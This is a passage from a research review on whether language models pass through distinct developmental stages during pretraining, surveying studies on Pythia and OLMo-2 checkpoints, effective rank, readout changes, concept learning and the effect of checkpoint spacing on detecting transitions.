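The choice of checkpoints affects which features the crosscoder finds. Twenty of the 32 checkpoints come from before step 10,000, the first 7 percent of the run, and the crosscoder gives each checkpoint equal weight. A feature that forms at step 14,000 and lasts to the end is present for 90 percent of the run but in only 12 checkpoints. Adding it to the dictionary therefore reduces the total error less than adding an equally strong feature that forms at step 1,000.

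Another measure of internal change is the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a model's activations use. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the final activations for many texts and calculated the share pᵢ of variance along each principal component. The effective rank is

exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

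Effective rank measures how many directions the variance of a model's representations is spread over. It equals 100 if the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. In Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion, the effective rank fell sharply during warm-up, then grew two- to threefold, and then declined again. During the growth phase, predictions came to match the frequencies of word sequences in the training data more closely. Accuracy on trivia questions improved mainly during the later decline.

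The number of phases may not be three. Li and colleagues note that the effective rank of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model may have begun another expansion and contraction late in training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* compares the same sequence with a theory that has a single change, from a "drifting" phase to a "working" phase.

The effective rank can also change without a change in ability. Removing the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2-7B's activations left its accuracy on a science test at 97 percent, while keeping only those ten reduced it to 16 percent. Effective rank depends on how variance is distributed, so it is a poor guide to which directions the model needs for such a test.

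*Learning to Read Out* examined when the readout, the model's output matrix, changes most. It combined six measures of change between neighbouring checkpoints, using 32 checkpoints per model. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined measure peaked between steps 512 and 1,600.

Unlike most studies of stages, this one used a null model, made by shifting each measure in time by a separate random amount. The shifts preserved each measure's shape but removed any systematic alignment with the others. The observed peak was higher than expected by chance in all three Pythia models (p = 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04). In OLMo-2-7B, the peak came between steps 9,000 and 28,000 and was not significantly higher than expected by chance (p = 0.12).

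The result also makes it harder to date when a model learns grammar. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could classify subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's outputs were still at chance on verb agreement. A rise in accuracy can therefore mark when the readout begins to use information already present in the activations.

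Experiments with 31-million-parameter models support this. Giving the readout a higher learning rate made it develop earlier but hardly changed the final loss. Halving the warm-up period did not shift the readout's development at the available checkpoints, which counts against warm-up as the cause. However, the experiments used only one small model for each setting.

Individual concepts don't always have a single date either. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts, such as part of speech, through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For each concept, they used a probe to find the k directions that encode it, out of d in total, and calculated

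log₂[(share of the squared loss gradient in those directions) / (k/d)]

Subtracting the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels gives Concept Energy, which is positive when the loss is especially sensitive to the concept's directions.

For grammatical and semantic categories in Pythia-1B, Concept Energy mostly peaked between training steps 64 and 1,000. For word frequency, it peaked early, fell and rose again, so the model may learn some concepts in several episodes. The first peak came before the steepest improvement in the probe for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. But a concept can have several peaks and only one steepest improvement, so using the earliest peak makes this order more likely.

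### Agreement across seeds

*PolyPythias* is the most systematic test across random seeds. It used all 154 checkpoints from each of ten runs at five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Its hidden Markov models had five states at every size, so a run that passes through all five in order must have four boundaries. The table gives the average position of each boundary.

| Parameters | First boundary | Second | Third | Fourth |
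|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

At the four smaller sizes, the boundaries varied between seeds by only a few thousand steps. At 410 million parameters, the first three boundaries had standard deviations of more than 20,000 steps. The paper's text puts the first three boundaries at or before step 10,000, which does not fit these figures.

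The spacing suggests that many of the later boundaries divide a gradual trend. In the smallest model, splitting the run after step 5,000 into four equal parts would put boundaries at steps 39,500, 74,000 and 108,500, close to the observed ones.

The models' behaviour gives better evidence of an early change. Accuracy on several benchmarks began to improve around step 1,000, and linear probes for most linguistic tasks improved rapidly until about step 10,000. Step 10,000 is only a rough date for the benchmarks, because the researchers tested only steps 3,000 and 13,000 in that part of the run. The directions the probes used also shifted most around the end of warm-up and then settled as the learning rate fell. The runs shared a learning-rate schedule, which may explain some of the agreement between them.

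Changing the order of the training data tests whether stages depend on what a model is trained on first. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared several orderings and found the same five hidden states in each, although models spent different amounts of time in them. But the study fitted one hidden Markov model to all the orderings together, so the orderings share states partly because of the method.

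### Later boundaries in larger models

The clearest boundaries late in training come from Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*. They tested OLMo-2 models of four sizes, at 26 checkpoints each, on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They then used a regression to predict the models' answers from how often each name appeared in the training data, its position in the question, and the true values. At each checkpoint, they identified the dominant strategy as the one that most reduced the regression's accuracy when removed.

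The 32-billion-parameter model first favoured the more frequent name, then a particular position in the question, and finally the correct answer. The switch to the correct answer came at about 400 billion tokens in this model and about 1 trillion in the 13-billion-parameter model. It did not appear in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models. Larger models can therefore go through transitions that smaller ones do not. These changes need not be abrupt, because the dominant strategy switches wherever two strategies' curves cross, even if both curves are changing slowly.

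Chan and colleagues also trained 163-million-parameter models, with three seeds for each setting, and varied the share of training text that contained solved comparisons. With no such text or only 0.01 percent, the model settled on a position and never learned the task. With 0.1 percent, it went through all three strategies and began to answer correctly around step 2,500. With 1 percent, it went directly from frequency to the correct answer. A small change in the data can remove a stage or make it too short to detect.

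*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested 91 tasks on models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using about 20 checkpoints per model. For each task, the researchers recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, such as 80 percent. Tasks passed the threshold in a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models.

The order was not consistent when each task was dated by the point where it reached a fixed fraction of the model's own best score, which is closer to the centre of a transition. The agreement found with a fixed score threshold may therefore partly reflect task difficulty, since easier tasks tend to pass such a threshold first even if a model learns all of them gradually over the same period.

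Other evidence points to changes after the early window. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated how much training examples contributed to learning in six Pythia models. The average contribution was highest in the middle of training for five of the models, while the 160-million-parameter model had high contributions both early and late. This suggests that training after the first few thousand steps isn't one uninterrupted plateau, but it doesn't establish a common boundary between stages.

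Outside researchers can't repeat these analyses on the strongest closed models, because the developers don't publish their checkpoints. Two reports on large open runs describe boundaries that come from the training recipe. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a flagship model trained on 7.05 trillion tokens, after which the developers changed the data, discarded the optimiser's internal state and warmed up the learning rate again. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the loss fell steadily for about 20 trillion tokens, then dropped sharply when the developers switched datasets and began lowering the learning rate. A change-point method would probably find both boundaries.

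The published loss curve of a large run can also leave out parts of training. While training K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model, its developers returned to an earlier checkpoint 43 times after problems, once discarding more than 22,000 steps. The published curve joins the parts they kept, so an analyst could mistake a jump at one of these joins for a transition.

### Three readings of the evidence

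Large models, like small ones, may pass through a few global stages. According to a 2024 conjecture, development stays simple at this broad level as models grow, so unrelated abilities and internal measures should change together at a few points in training. The common order that Michaelov and colleagues found supports this, as does the readout's reorganisation in Pythia. Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B follow different timetables, which is evidence against stages occurring at the same times in every model, but they could still occur in the same order.

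Under a rival interpretation, stages are only roughly discrete, because a model learns many components in parallel. Some components are useless until others exist. For example, the 3-million-parameter model that Hoogland and colleagues studied could not learn common sequences of three or four tokens until it could use positional information. An ability that depends on two weak components grows slowly at first and faster as both improve, so it can follow an S-shaped curve without a model-wide change.

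This reading predicts that larger models will learn more components at once, with a stable order mainly where one depends on another. In Pythia-6.9B, previous-token features did come before induction features, which depend on them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* also found that tasks combining several operations usually emerged after the operations themselves. That second result is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems, because the same order could appear even if the model had no separate combining skill to learn. If a model performs each of two operations correctly 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes both only 64 percent of the time, so the combined task would pass the threshold later.

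On the third reading, local transitions are real but form a continuum. Individual tokens, features and tasks change over limited periods, but these periods overlap so much that the whole model has no natural boundaries between stages. Larger models would still have sharp local transitions, but measuring more transitions would fill the gaps between apparent stages. The wide spread in when tokens are learned and when induction features form supports this view.

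In-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text, shows why it is hard to choose between these readings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed constant. This happened in models of many sizes, as would be expected if the stage were global.

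But most induction features in Pythia-6.9B appeared much later, between about 20 and 200 billion training tokens. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) likewise found that easier aspects of in-context learning arise early and quickly, while more complex ones develop gradually. An early transition in the average can therefore be followed by a long period of gradual, more specialised learning.

The interpretations lead to the most clearly different predictions about unrelated abilities. OLMo-2-32B began to compare countries correctly at about 400 billion tokens. If it entered a global stage then, many tasks unrelated to comparison should also change at that time. If it learned abilities in parallel, mainly tasks with shared components should change together. If learning was a continuum, there should be no general gap in activity before or after that point. Chan and colleagues' results can't be used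 to test which prediction is right because all nine of their tasks involve comparison.

### Why the agreed boundaries come early

The boundaries that several Pythia studies agree on all fall within the first few percent of training.

| Change | Study | Pythia models | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word forms become more likely | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues | 70M to 12B | About 50 to between 500 and 5,000 |
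| Subject–verb agreement improves | Bayazit and colleagues | 1B | 64 to 2,000 |
| Concept Energy peaks for most categories | Wang, Mallinar and colleagues | 1B | 64 to 1,000 |
| Readout reorganises | *Learning to Read Out* | 160M, 1B, 6.9B | 512 to 1,600 |
| Most new features begin to form | Ge and colleagues | 160M, 6.9B | About 1,000 |

These changes look almost simultaneous on a linear axis but are spread out on a logarithmic one. We would also expect some clustering early in training even without global stages. If transitions were spread evenly over the logarithm of training time, 58 percent would come before step 1,000 and 78 percent before step 10,000.

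Early changes are also easier to separate. Pythia's schedule includes six checkpoints from step 64 to step 2,000. If its developers had saved only every thousandth step, the same period would contain two, and several changes in the table would look like one. A similar group of short transitions late in the run could look like one event because checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart.

A lasting change can still be detected when checkpoints are far apart. In Ge and colleagues' selection, the last eight checkpoints are about 13,700 steps apart. If a lasting feature formed within 2,000 steps, it would still be present at the next checkpoint. The analyst would see that it had formed, but not how quickly, or in what order relative to others in the same gap. Missing checkpoints therefore better explain why an analysis lacks detail about late changes than why it finds none.

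The measures also detect early learning more easily than later learning, because grammar accuracy has little room for another large rise once it exceeds 90 percent. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that semantic embeddings, the model's internal representations of word meaning, settle later, levelling off after about 100 billion tokens in Pythia and about 2 trillion in OLMo 3. However, they measured similarity to the final checkpoint, and this similarity must reach its maximum at the end of the run even if the embeddings drift without stages.

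Researchers could make a fairer comparison by thinning out the early checkpoints to match the spacing of the later ones, then checking which early boundaries remain distinct. They would also need tasks that models learn late, with closely spaced checkpoints around each improvement. They could then use the random time shifts from *Learning to Read Out* to test whether unrelated tasks improve together more often than expected by chance. If the tasks don't improve together, even with dense checkpoints, the lack of agreed late boundaries probably reflects how the model develops. If they do, the existing records have been too sparse, or the chosen tasks too easy, to reveal late stages.
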